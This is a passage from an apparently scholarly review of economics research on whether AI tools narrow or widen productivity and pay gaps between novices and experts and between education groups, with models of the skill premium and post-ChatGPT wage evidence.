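The assistant closed three quarters of the gap between the education groups. The remaining 0.14 is small enough to be due to chance. Less educated people with the assistant scored more than twice as far above the baseline as more educated people without it. In the two-task model, this is roughly what happens when the tool is better than both workers at nearly everything. Only 13 percent of the less educated and 21 percent of the more educated got near-perfect scores with AI, so the upper limit of the scale does not fully explain the narrowing.

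Differences in the chat logs may help explain why a gap might remain. The more and less educated groups both sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 percent of the task, but the more educated gave more detailed instructions. About 64 percent of the people who used the assistant pasted its text into their answer unchanged, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

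This is good evidence that AI can do much of what schooling contributes to a written business task, but the design probably favoured the assistant. The researchers had loaded the report into it beforehand and made sure that the task needed no outside knowledge. In an ordinary office, part of the work is finding out which facts matter and who has them. An AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers and might have given higher marks to text written by AI. However, two economics students marked a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant, and their scores closely matched the model's.

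The choice of task also determines whether there is a gap for AI to narrow. In a representative sample of working-age people in Britain, a 2025 study by Haslberger and colleagues found that performance without AI did not differ by education, so its tasks could not test whether AI narrows an education gap.

### Where stronger workers gained more

Three of the ten studies listed by Benzell and Myers found that AI helped stronger performers more than weaker ones. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI assistant based on GPT-4 that offered business advice. On average it had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but it raised earnings for entrepreneurs who had been doing well and lowered them for those who had been doing badly. Roldán-Monés gave AI to students in a university debating competition, and the stronger debaters improved more. Kim and colleagues found that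 AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers in an experiment on investment analysis.

Difficulty does not seem to explain why high performers gained more on these tasks, because consulting and legal work are also hard and AI narrowed the gaps between workers there. The explanation is still common, and *The Economist* argued for it in June 2025, noting that newer studies looked at more complex work and found larger gains for high performers. Benzell and Myers reject it on theoretical grounds. In their two-task model, the effect depends on how the tool compares with the workers' skills. That is plausible, but it is hard to test against published studies because few experiments measure how well the tool does the task alone.

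Whether people have to judge the AI's advice is a better way to separate the two groups of studies. When a support worker or a business writer gets a good draft from AI, it is almost the finished product. A Kenyan shopkeeper who gets ten suggestions for raising sales still has to pick the one that suits the shop and carry it out. A debater has to deliver the argument aloud and answer an opponent, and an investor has to decide how much weight to give the analysis.

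The losses among the weaker entrepreneurs support this explanation. The two-task model assumes that workers use the tool only when it does better than they would, and such workers could not lose by having it. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that results like these suggest people misjudge the tool. Dell'Acqua and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their consultants a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's ability. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, according to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an online guide to this research. The consultants had done better with the same model on other tasks, so the problem was knowing when to trust it.

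Judging AI output is a separate skill from doing the job. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomized experiment in education, the participants who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the AI, filtering them and checking them. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained. If this also holds at work, a tool that requires judgment could change which workers are ahead and by how much. Short training and a more structured way of working reduced the differences between participants without lowering the average.

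The argument that judgment explains why AI narrowed performance gaps in some studies but not others rests on comparing about ten studies, which also differ in country, tool and outcome measured. Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit, which depend on customers and competitors, while most of the studies that found narrower gaps measured how fast or how well people completed a set task.

Even within one occupation, the results conflict. Cui and colleagues found that AI helped less experienced programmers most. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science*, led by Simone Daniotti, of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers used AI most, yet the productivity gains went to experienced ones. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative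 AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) suggests that this is likely to widen income gaps in the industry.

Cui and colleagues have the stronger design for measuring cause and effect because they randomly assigned access to the tool. Daniotti and colleagues observed what programmers chose to do, but they covered many more people and a later period. The findings may conflict partly because the first study measured assigned tasks finished at a company and the second measured contributions to public projects.

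### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The tools in these studies mostly offered text or advice for a person to use, but programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents. Hidalgo-Pérez expected agents to benefit experts more because agents' work is harder to check, and several recent datasets are relevant to this prediction.

The largest comparison, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before adopting any such tool. It counts commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save to a project. The table shows the effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for the least and most active quarters of developers. The extra commits are the baseline multiplied by the percentage gain.

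| Tool | Least active: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits | Most active: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | 0.9 | 85% | 0.8 | 24.4 | 21% | 5.1 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer (2025–26) | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |
| Agents that work alone (2025–26) | 0.3 | 105% | 0.3 | 20.2 | 7% | 1.4 |

The least active developers gained more from every type of tool, in percentage terms, than the most active. Autocomplete narrowed the relative gap between the two groups by about 42 log points, and agents that work alongside the developer narrowed it by about 67. But the most active developers gained several times as many commits, so the absolute gap grew. The constant-elasticity model predicted both results for a tool that substitutes for skill.

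These figures do not support the idea that agents reward experts more than autocomplete did, but activity is a weak measure of skill. Someone who makes one public commit every two weeks may be a beginner or a senior engineer whose work is private. The researchers also could not randomize who adopted the tools. To check whether people adopt tools when they are about to code more, they studied Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. In the long run, commits rose by 23 percent among Docker adopters and by 109 percent among adopters of agents that work alongside the developer, so the timing of adoption is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

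Using all three types of tool raised commits by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which makes them strong complements. By the substitution rule, developers who are better at reviewing and combining code should gain most in finished software, even if beginners gain most in code written. The gains by quarter are measured in commits, so they do not test this prediction.

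Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring expertise itself. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Its AI model rated each user's command of the task from the transcript, so an accountant who could not program but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without writing any code in 19 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

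These figures don't establish the reverse of the customer-support result, although *Who the Agent Rewards* treats them as if they do. Anthropic had no comparison group working without the agent, and experts would succeed more often than novices even without it. If novices would have completed 3 percent of these tasks on their own and experts 25 percent, then success rates of 15 and 30 percent with the agent would mean that it had narrowed the gap. The ratings are also open to doubt because the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert.

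In Anthropic's data, people in software jobs succeeded in 34 percent of sessions that produced code, and people in other occupations succeeded in 29 percent. That gap is much smaller than the one between novices and everyone else. Training in programming seems to matter less than it did, while understanding the problem still matters a lot. Most of the advantage comes from basic competence, since experts did only a little better than intermediate users.

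A study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago of companies that use Cursor, a coding tool, also suggests that experience helps people work with agents. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, companies completed 39 percent more code merges after the agent became the default. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience were 6 percent more likely to accept the agent's code, whereas with autocomplete the less experienced accepted more. Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, an article on Cursor's own site, adds that experienced developers more often wrote a plan before coding. Good planning may lead to better code that developers accept more often, but the acceptance rate does not measure how much more they produce.

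Randomized evidence on agents is more limited, and we can learn little from it about novices. In early 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for in their own projects. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that people working on code they know well are the group most likely to have efficient habits already, so we can't infer from their slowdown what would happen to beginners.

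The result is also old by the standards of this technology. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial but considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who volunteered. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

Inexperience with AI agents can hold back even skilled workers. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers at a company tried an AI agent on two separate days. It did not help them finish more tasks, work faster or write programs that functioned better. The researchers attributed much of this to the developers' inexperience with agents. From the first day to the second, the quality and readability of the code improved relative to work without AI. A first workplace trial may therefore understate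 what experts eventually gain.

Outside programming, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested an agent at Alibaba that talked to customers directly. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 support workers supervised the agent on routine chats and handled the rest themselves, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. Chats became shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the ones assigned to the agent. Supervisors could rescue a chat when the agent could not solve the problem, but did worse when they stepped in after the customer was already angry. The average results do not show whether new or experienced workers coped better. However, the job now included supervising the agent, and workers who are good at answering customers may not be good at noticing when a chat is about to go wrong.

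Among research economists, Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang found that greater exposure to AI went with a smaller output gap between those with and without research assistants, but a larger gap between senior and junior researchers. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*, juniors used AI more heavily and more often used agents, so seniors seem to have gained more from each use. This is a correlation in one unusual profession, but it is consistent with AI replacing an assistant's work while leaving the researcher to choose the question.

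This evidence still lacks a trial that gives a current agent to a random half of the novices and a random half of the experts, then measures finished work in each group. Until someone runs one, there is more reason to think that people who understand the task get more out of agents than that agents widen the gap in output between novices and experts.

### From output to pay

Nearly all of these studies measure output in one job for a few hours, weeks or months, while the staff and the division of work stay the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they could not observe wages, the number of workers the company wanted or the skills of the people it hired. A company whose novices improve might hire more of them, redesign the job to need less skill, or look for a system to replace them. Each choice would affect pay differently, even with the same narrowing of differences in output.

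The design of some experiments rules out an effect on pay. Cruces and colleagues paid participants by rank, but compared each person only with others in the same education group who had the same access to AI. A third of every group received nothing, a third a middle amount and a third the full prize of about $18. Average pay was therefore the same for the more and less educated, with or without AI, although the gap in their scores was three quarters smaller with AI. The researchers did this partly for fairness, and it makes sense in an experiment, but it means that participants' earnings can't show how AI affects wage inequality.

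Pay is tied more closely to output at Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues report that support workers earn an amount per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus. If an AI assistant lets weaker workers close more chats and get better ratings, their pay should rise relative to their colleagues' pay, at least until the company cuts the rate. It might well do that, since it could attract workers for less money if chats took less time and skill.

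Experiments also give everyone in the treatment group the same access, and usually some instruction. Outside experiments, people choose whether to use AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that senior engineers at Microsoft were more likely than mid-level ones to try a new command-line agent in early 2026, and junior engineers were less likely. If stronger workers adopt a tool sooner, it could widen the output gap within a company even though it would narrow the gap among people who all use it.

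The customer-support study also challenges the theory's assumption that skill stays with its owner. The best support workers' conversations helped train the assistant that made their newer colleagues more productive, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that companies generally do not pay top workers for this data. These veterans have lost no skill, but they have less reason to expect higher wages than novices who now solve almost as many problems.

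## Machines, the supply of graduates and the price of skill

When one company adopts an AI assistant, what graduates can earn elsewhere hardly changes, but when most companies adopt such tools, employers want a different mix of workers, and the price of skill changes even for people who never use the tools. The size of the change depends on what each kind of worker can produce and how many workers of each kind there are.

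Mincer's theory does not explain what sets the price of skill. A student deciding whether to stay in school takes the return r as given, and the wage equation only measures r. The theory therefore cannot explain why the American return to a year of college rose between 1980 and 2017. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) estimates that it rose from 7.6 to 14.1 log points.

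### The race between education and technology

In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described graduates' relative pay as the outcome of a race between technology, which keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, and education, which keeps raising the supply. Relative pay rises when demand grows faster than supply. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy fitted this idea to American wages from 1963 to 1987, and Claudia Goldin and Katz extended it to the whole twentieth century in their 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*.

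The model has two kinds of labour. Write C for the amount of college labour and H for the amount of high school labour (Autor and colleagues split people who attended college without graduating evenly between the two). Output is

Q = [α(aC)^m + (1 − α)(bH)^m]^(1/m), where m = 1 − 1/σ

Here a and b measure how efficient technology makes each group, α is the weight of college work in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the groups. If employers pay each group its marginal product, the wage ratio equals the ratio of the two marginal products. Taking logarithms gives

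**ln(w_C / w_H) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(C/H)]**

with D = σ ln(α/(1 − α)) + (σ − 1) ln(a/b). D collects everything that technology does to the relative demand for graduates. A larger supply of graduates narrows the gap, and narrows it less when employers can easily swap one group for the other.

Using data from 1914 to 2017, Autor and colleagues estimate σ at about 1.62, so a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative wage by about 6 percent. Most other estimates lie between 1 and 2.5. The table shows how fast the supply of college workers and the demand for them grew relative to high school workers, in log points a year.

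| Period | Growth in supply | Growth in demand | Change in premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 2.57 | 1.66 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | 2.63 | 1.80 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | 3.51 | 3.63 | 0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

In 1979 the graduate wage premium was 40 log points, which means that graduates earned 49 percent more. Over the next two decades, demand for graduates outgrew supply by 4.21 − 2.28 = 1.93 log points a year. Dividing by the elasticity of substitution, 1.62, gives a rise in the premium of 1.19 log points a year, or 24 in total, which took it to 64 log points, or about 90 percent. If supply had kept growing at 3.51 log points a year, as it had in the previous twenty years, the premium would have risen by only 0.43 a year, to 49 log points, or 63 percent. The slower growth in the supply of graduates therefore accounts for about 15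 of the 24 log points. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 had only 1.1 more than those born in 1951.

D is the weak point because nobody observes it. Autor and colleagues calculate it by rearranging the equation, so it includes everything other than supply that changed relative pay, such as weaker unions and a lower real minimum wage. Their best evidence that much of D is technology is that firms and industries shifted towards graduates even as graduates became more expensive, which they would probably not have done if only wage-setting rules had changed.

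The same work links the returns to schooling to overall inequality, as Mincer's variance formula does. Autor and colleagues recalculated 1980 wages using the 2017 returns to schooling, and 2017 wages using the 1980 returns. The variance of log hourly wages rose from 0.250 to 0.373 between those years, and higher returns to schooling accounted for 57 percent of the rise. They accounted for 75 percent of the rise before 2000 but only 38 percent afterwards, when most of the increase came from growing differences among graduates.

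### Machines that need skilled workers

In 1969 the economist Zvi Griliches proposed a more concrete source of demand for skill. According to his hypothesis, capital-skill complementarity, machines replace unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones, so investment in machines raises the relative demand for skill. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (1997), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality*, built this into a production function with four inputs: buildings and other structures (B), equipment (K), skilled labour (S) and unskilled labour (U). Leaving out a factor for general productivity, it is

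**Y = B^α × [μU^p + (1 − μ)(λK^q + (1 − λ)S^q)^(p/q)]^((1 − α)/p)**

The inner bracket combines equipment and skilled labour into a bundle, which the outer bracket combines with unskilled labour. The letters α, μ and λ are weights. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour is 1/(1 − q), and the elasticity between the bundle and unskilled labour is 1/(1 − p). The original estimates, for the United States from 1963 to 1992, were 0.67 and 1.67 respectively. By these estimates, equipment complements skilled workers and substitutes for unskilled ones.

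If workers' own efficiency does not change, the premium grows at the rate

(1 − p) × (growth of U − growth of S) + (p − q) × e × (growth of K − growth of S)

where e is equipment's share of the bundle. The estimates imply that p is 0.40 and q is −0.50. Suppose that equipment grows by 8 percent a year, skilled labour by 2 percent and unskilled labour not at all, and that e is a third. The larger supply of skilled workers pushes the premium down by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 percent a year. Extra equipment per skilled worker pushes it up by 0.9 × ⅓ × 6 = 1.8 percent, so the premium rises by 0.6 percent a year. Because q is negative, e shrinks as equipment accumulates, and the same rate of investment gradually does less for the premium.

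With this function, Krusell and colleagues accounted for nearly all the movement in the premium over thirty years using measurable inputs. They attributed to cheaper equipment what the race model attributes to an unexplained trend. Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*, tested the model on later data. With parameters estimated on data up to 1992, it predicted the premium well until the mid-2010s, even though the stock of equipment had grown more than eightyfold since 1963. But it also predicted that workers' share of national income would rise to about 78 percent, and the share instead drifted down from around 69.

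When Ohanian and colleagues re-estimated the parameters with data up to 2019, the elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour rose to 0.76, so the two had become slightly weaker complements. They suggest that artificial intelligence and machine learning may have begun to replace skilled jobs. Their data offer little direct support for this. The estimate rose mainly because a lower value made the model overpredict labour's share of income.

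Historical evidence gives a better reason to doubt that machines will always favour the skilled. In *People and Machines*, Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2026) used immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 to study how factories combined capital with literate and illiterate workers. Capital at first complemented both groups, but the less skilled more, and its complementarity shifted towards the skilled only around 1890.

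### When AI replaces graduates

Robots mostly replace workers without degrees, whereas AI can write reports and code and help diagnose disease. Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, put both machines into one production function. Robots combine with low-skill workers to do one set of tasks, and AI (G) combines with high-skill workers (S) to do another. The exponent φ sets how easily AI replaces high-skill workers, through the elasticity 1/(1 − φ). The exponent γ does the same for the two sets of tasks, and so for the two groups of workers, through 1/(1 − γ). If the numbers of workers and robots stay fixed, the premium is proportional to

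**[βS^φ + (1 − β)G^φ]^(γ/φ − 1)**

where β is the weight of high-skill workers. More AI always makes the bracket larger, so everything depends on the sign of the exponent. **The premium falls if, and only if, γ is smaller than φ**, meaning that AI replaces high-skill workers more easily than low-skill workers do. AI lowers the value of graduates by competing with them, but it also makes the work they do cheaper, which draws demand away from low-skill tasks. The premium falls when competition with graduates is the stronger force. If γ equals φ, AI has no effect on the premium.

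In the models of both Krusell and colleagues and Bloom and colleagues, a machine's effect on the skill premium depends on whether it replaces skilled workers more easily than unskilled workers do. For equipment, the elasticity of substitution with skilled workers was 0.67, against 1.67 between unskilled and skilled workers, so the premium rose. For AI, Bloom and colleagues assume 2 and 1.5 respectively, so the premium falls in their model.

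In their simulation, high-skill workers earn 2.00 times as much as others when there is no AI. The ratio drops to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the stock of robots, and to 1.52 when it is worth twice as much. Part of the narrowing comes from a fall in graduates' own pay. These numbers are a poor forecast, partly because half the stock of robots is less than $9 billion, a small fraction of what companies have since invested in AI. The size of the drop also depends on the model's counting workers in people and AI in dollars, and on the 5 percent weight it assumes for AI. Whether the premium rises or falls depends only on γ and φ.

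Neither exponent is known with much certainty. Bloom and colleagues chose φ by judgment because they had no estimate of how easily AI replaces graduates across a whole economy. In an experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues, AI closed three quarters of the gap between education groups on one written task. This suggests that AI can replace graduates easily, but only for that task.

The elasticity of substitution between college and high school workers may have risen a lot. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) estimates that it was about 2.5 from 1961 to 1996 and about 6 from 1997 to 2023. If 6 is right, AI would lower graduates' relative pay only if it could replace them very easily. But the margin of error runs from roughly 3 to more than 30, so the estimate doesn't settle whether AI raises or lowers their relative pay.

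### Who learns new technology first

The models so far treat skill as something that a machine either needs or replaces. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps suggested in 1966 that skill also matters because educated people take up new methods faster. They had farmers in mind, among whom the better educated tended to adopt innovations earlier. In 1975 Theodore Schultz extended the idea to any situation where people have to recognise a new problem and work out how to solve it. On this view, graduates earn more partly because they are better at coping with change.

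In Nelson and Phelps's model, people close a fraction c of the gap between their own methods and the best available ones each year, and c rises with education. If the best methods improve at a rate v, a person's level settles at c/(c + v) of the best. Suppose c is 0.2 for a graduate and 0.1 for a non-graduate. When v is 2 percent a year, the graduate works at 91 percent of the best available level and the non-graduate at 83 percent, a lead of 9 percent. When v is 6 percent, they work at 77 and 63 percent, and the lead grows to 23 percent, although neither person's education has changed. If progress stopped, both would eventually reach the best methods and the lead would disappear.

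In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo measured how long graduates keep their advantage. They identified new technologies from pairs of words that spread through American patents, matched them to Wikipedia entries, and searched for the same words in 300 million job advertisements. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a summary of this and related research, the share of jobs tied to a technology that need a degree falls from 57 percent when the technology first appears to 34 percent after 80 years. The number of people who work with a technology peaks 35 years after its introduction.

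The premium in their model therefore depends on the mix of old and new technologies in use. Before 1970, 25 to 30 influential technologies appeared each year. The number peaked near 250 in the late 1980s and fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. With these counts, the model produces a 32 percent rise in the premium between 1980 and 2010, followed by a flattening as the technologies of the 1980s and 1990s matured. Unlike in Nelson and Phelps's model, a permanently higher rate of invention raises the premium only temporarily, because the new technologies also grow old and the mix returns to what it was.

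In *New Technologies and the College Premium*, an earlier draft, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025) use computers to illustrate their contrast with Krusell and colleagues. If skilled workers complement equipment, they keep their advantage with computers permanently. If they are only quicker to learn, the advantage fades once everybody can use a computer. In the draft, they attribute about a quarter of the growth in demand for graduates since 1980 to the faster pace of invention, which leaves most of it to other changes in production.

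Few job advertisements in the data listed a degree requirement, so the researchers estimated the need for a degree from the share of graduates in each occupation in 2010. An advertisement for a judge counts as 98 percent college work and one for a paralegal as 45 percent. This measure can detect a technology spreading from judges to paralegals, but it misses any change in the education of paralegals themselves. Independent evidence still supports the same conclusion. In work by David Autor and colleagues, also covered by the NBER summary, job titles new to the census between 2000 and 2018 paid 4.7 log points more than comparable older work, while those from the 1970s paid slightly less.

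In the learning model, the premium should rise for some decades if AI speeds up the arrival of new technologies in general, but it could fall if AI itself takes little effort to learn. The 2025 draft cites a model by Francesco Caselli in which technologies that are easy to learn reduce inequality and those that are hard to learn increase it. A chatbot is easy to start using, but learning to use AI well may be hard because its answers need checking.

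### The premium from 1980 to 2022

Americans with a college degree earned about 39 percent more than those with a high school diploma in 1980 and 79 percent more in 2000 (McKay 2025, *What happened to the college wage premium?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). The gap stopped growing after 2000 and stayed between about 67 and 80 percent in the data that Bengali and colleagues use.

Other economists date the end of the rise later. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz (2025) finds that the premium rose until 2015 and then stayed flat. Much of the disagreement probably comes from who counts as a graduate. Bengali and colleagues compare people with only a bachelor's degree to people with only a high school diploma. The series Katz updates includes people with postgraduate degrees, and the return to a year of postgraduate study kept rising, from 13.1 log points in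 2000 to 17.6 in 2017.

The original race model does not easily explain the plateau. When Bengali and colleagues fitted a version of it to data from 1961–1996 and projected it forward, the projection exceeded the actual premium by a growing margin, which reached about 25 log points in 2023. The supply of graduates kept rising, but not fast enough to account for the difference. They conclude that demand was the main cause, because technology stopped favouring graduates so strongly and employers found it easier to use high school workers instead. Job advertisements fit this account. McKay reports that in 2010 there were 1.2 online postings requiring a degree for every one that did not, and by 2020 there were only 0.6.

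Slower growth in demand itself needs explaining, and the models disagree about its cause. Hassan and colleagues attribute it to an earlier wave of inventions becoming ordinary. Katz thinks the race model needs to treat occupations as bundles of tasks and to distinguish older computers, which mostly automate routine work, from AI, which may automate non-routine work.

As Bengali pointed out to McKay, AI tools cannot have started the plateau in the premium, because it began long before they reached most workplaces. A flat or slightly falling premium after 2022 could be the continuation of a trend that was already two decades old. Evidence of AI's effect therefore has to come from something that changed when the tools arrived, such as a difference between occupations that use them heavily and those that do not.

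## Pay for schooling and experience since 2022

Economists can study AI's effect on wages by comparing them before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and by comparing occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as accounting, with those in which it can do very little, such as roofing. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses both comparisons to test whether AI changed what employers pay for a year of schooling and a year of experience. Most research uses these two numbers from Mincer's equation to help explain wages, but here they are the outcomes AI may have changed.

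The study distinguishes codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language, from tacit knowledge, such as a caseworker's sense of which clients need closer follow-up. Schooling mostly provides codified knowledge, and experience mostly tacit knowledge.

### Schooling and AI in the same pot

In the model, a worker with S years of schooling has codified knowledge E, which grows by a proportion λ with each year. AI supplies a further amount M, and the two simply add up, so Z = E + M. Experience gives the worker tacit knowledge T. Output is

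**Y = [αZ^m + (1 − α)T^m]^(1/m), where m = 1 − 1/σ**

and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between codified and tacit knowledge. Pay is proportional to output, so the return to schooling is

**r = λ × θ × (E/Z)**

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when codified knowledge rises by one percent. AI increases Z but leaves E alone, so E/Z falls by one percent for each percent that Z grows. θ can rise too, if σ is above 1, but always by less than one percent. The product therefore falls whatever the elasticity.

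The return to experience is (1 − θ) × g, where g is the proportional increase in tacit knowledge from another year of work. In the following example, λ is 20 percent, g is 10 percent, α is ½, and E and T are both 1. With these values, AI adds as much codified knowledge as the worker already had.

| Elasticity | Return to schooling before AI | With AI | Return to experience before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
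| 0.5 | 10% | 3.3% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 5.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.9% | 5% | 4.1% |

In this model, a better tool can only lower the return to schooling, whereas in the earlier constant-elasticity model it could raise or lower it. The difference arises because this model assumes that AI's knowledge replaces school knowledge unit for unit. If AI instead made school knowledge more useful, as a legal database might for someone with a law degree, the return could rise. The model's prediction depends mostly on the assumption of unit-for-unit replacement, so the wage data are a test of that assumption.

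The return to experience rises only if codified and tacit knowledge are complements. If they are, then as facts and procedures become easier to obtain, judgment limits output and employers pay more for it. People learn fastest in their first years of work, so the return rises most in those years.

In the model, experience can also lose value through obsolescence, because AI reduces the value of the veteran's routine knowledge that is tied to the old way of working. Suppose AI raises the weight of tacit knowledge in output from 0.50 to 0.55. A year of work adds 10 percent to tacit knowledge at three years of experience but only 2 percent at twenty-five, so the return to that year rises by 0.5 log points for the newer worker and 0.1 for the more experienced one. If obsolescence lowers both returns by 0.2 log points, the net change is +0.3 for the newer worker and −0.1 for the more experienced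 one. The model allows a late-career decline but doesn't require one, so finding a decline would not be strong evidence for the model.

Other economists make different assumptions about what knowledge AI supplies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought the customer-support assistant had picked up tacit knowledge from the best workers. If so, a beginner's first years of practice should be worth less. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model knowledge as a single quantity, and in their model an AI that only advises people helps the least knowledgeable most. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, if knowledge in that model stands for experience, pay should rise less steeply with experience throughout a career.

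### What happened to the two returns

The wage data come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, from January 2018 to June 2026. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ranked occupations by an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. The index scores each occupation by how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do, without distinguishing between AI helping workers and replacing them. The top quarter of occupations includes software developers, accountants, lawyers and secretaries. The bottom quarter includes truck drivers, janitors and waiters. The researchers dropped the middle half, which left wages for about 316,000 workers in 253 occupations.

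The wage equation lets the returns to schooling and experience differ between the two groups and change over time in each. It compares people within the same occupation and adjusts for characteristics such as sex, union membership and whether a worker is paid by the hour. Experience means years since leaving school, because the survey does not record time spent working.

| Return to a year of schooling, in log points | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
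|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 7.48 | 6.94 | −0.54 |
| Unexposed occupations | 1.70 | 1.71 | +0.01 |

The difference between the two changes is −0.55 log points (standard error 0.19), about 7 percent of the original return. Within the same exposed occupation, the pay gap between a worker with a high school diploma and one with a four-year degree shrinks from about 30 log points to 28.

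The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with 3 years of experience, barely changed for those with 15, and fell by 0.12 for those with 25. The change switches from positive to negative at about 18 years, but with more flexible curves fitted to the data, the switch comes anywhere between 13 and 19 years, and the decline is clear only after 30 or 35.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe this as a rotation in favour of early-career workers. The steeper profile means that a third or fourth year of work adds more to pay than it used to, but beginners don't necessarily earn more. The published estimates imply the following changes in pay in exposed occupations, relative to the changes for similar workers in unexposed ones.

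| Years since leaving school | 12 years of schooling | 16 years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 | −5.9 |
| 5 | −2.4 | −4.6 |
| 15 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| 25 | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −3.3 | −5.5 |

The figures are in log points. Only the −3.2 appears in the study; the others are calculated from its coefficients and are less reliable at the two ends of a career, where the choice of curve matters most. Pay fell most for new graduates and least for people in mid-career, which raised the return to early experience. In the customer-support experiment, AI narrowed the gap in output between novices and experienced colleagues, but in these occupations the pay gap widened.

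### The effect on wage dispersion

Under Mincer's variance formula, a fall in r from 7.48 to 6.94 log points multiplies the schooling part of the variance by (6.94/7.48)², or 0.86, a drop of 14 percent, if the spread of schooling stays the same. The study does not report how much schooling varies among people in the same occupation. If the standard deviation is two years, the schooling part would fall from 0.022 to 0.019. That change would be less than one percent of the total variance among all American workers in 2017, which was 0.373.

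This estimate is calculated from one coefficient and an assumed spread of schooling, and does not measure the actual change in wage dispersion. It is small because most of the effect of schooling on pay comes from the occupations it leads to, which a comparison within occupations leaves out. Before ChatGPT, 71 percent of workers in the exposed group had a degree, compared with 9 percent in the unexposed group.

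Before ChatGPT, workers in exposed occupations with 25 years of experience earned 26.8 log points more than those with five. The estimated changes add about one log point to this gap. Within exposed occupations, then, AI may have slightly narrowed the pay gap between more and less educated workers while slightly widening the gap between experienced workers and beginners.

### The dispute over top earners

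Absawy (2026), a working paper from Reichman University in Israel, combines the same survey with a measure of AI exposure and finds that the education premium rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think that how the survey records high pay explains an important part of the difference in findings.

Until March 2023, the Census Bureau top-coded weekly earnings above $2,884.61 (about $150,000 a year), recording them as exactly that amount. In April 2023, it began phasing in a new rule that records these earners at the average for the top 3 percent, recalculated each month. If that average were $4,500, a top-coded worker's recorded pay would jump by 44 log points without any raise. In exposed occupations, 19 percent of people with postgraduate degrees earn more than the limit, compared with under 3 percent of high school graduates, so the jump would add about 7 log points to the recorded pay gap between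 the two groups, just as AI tools were arriving. Average recorded pay in exposed occupations did rise relative to pay in unexposed ones, from 65 log points higher before ChatGPT to 69 after it.

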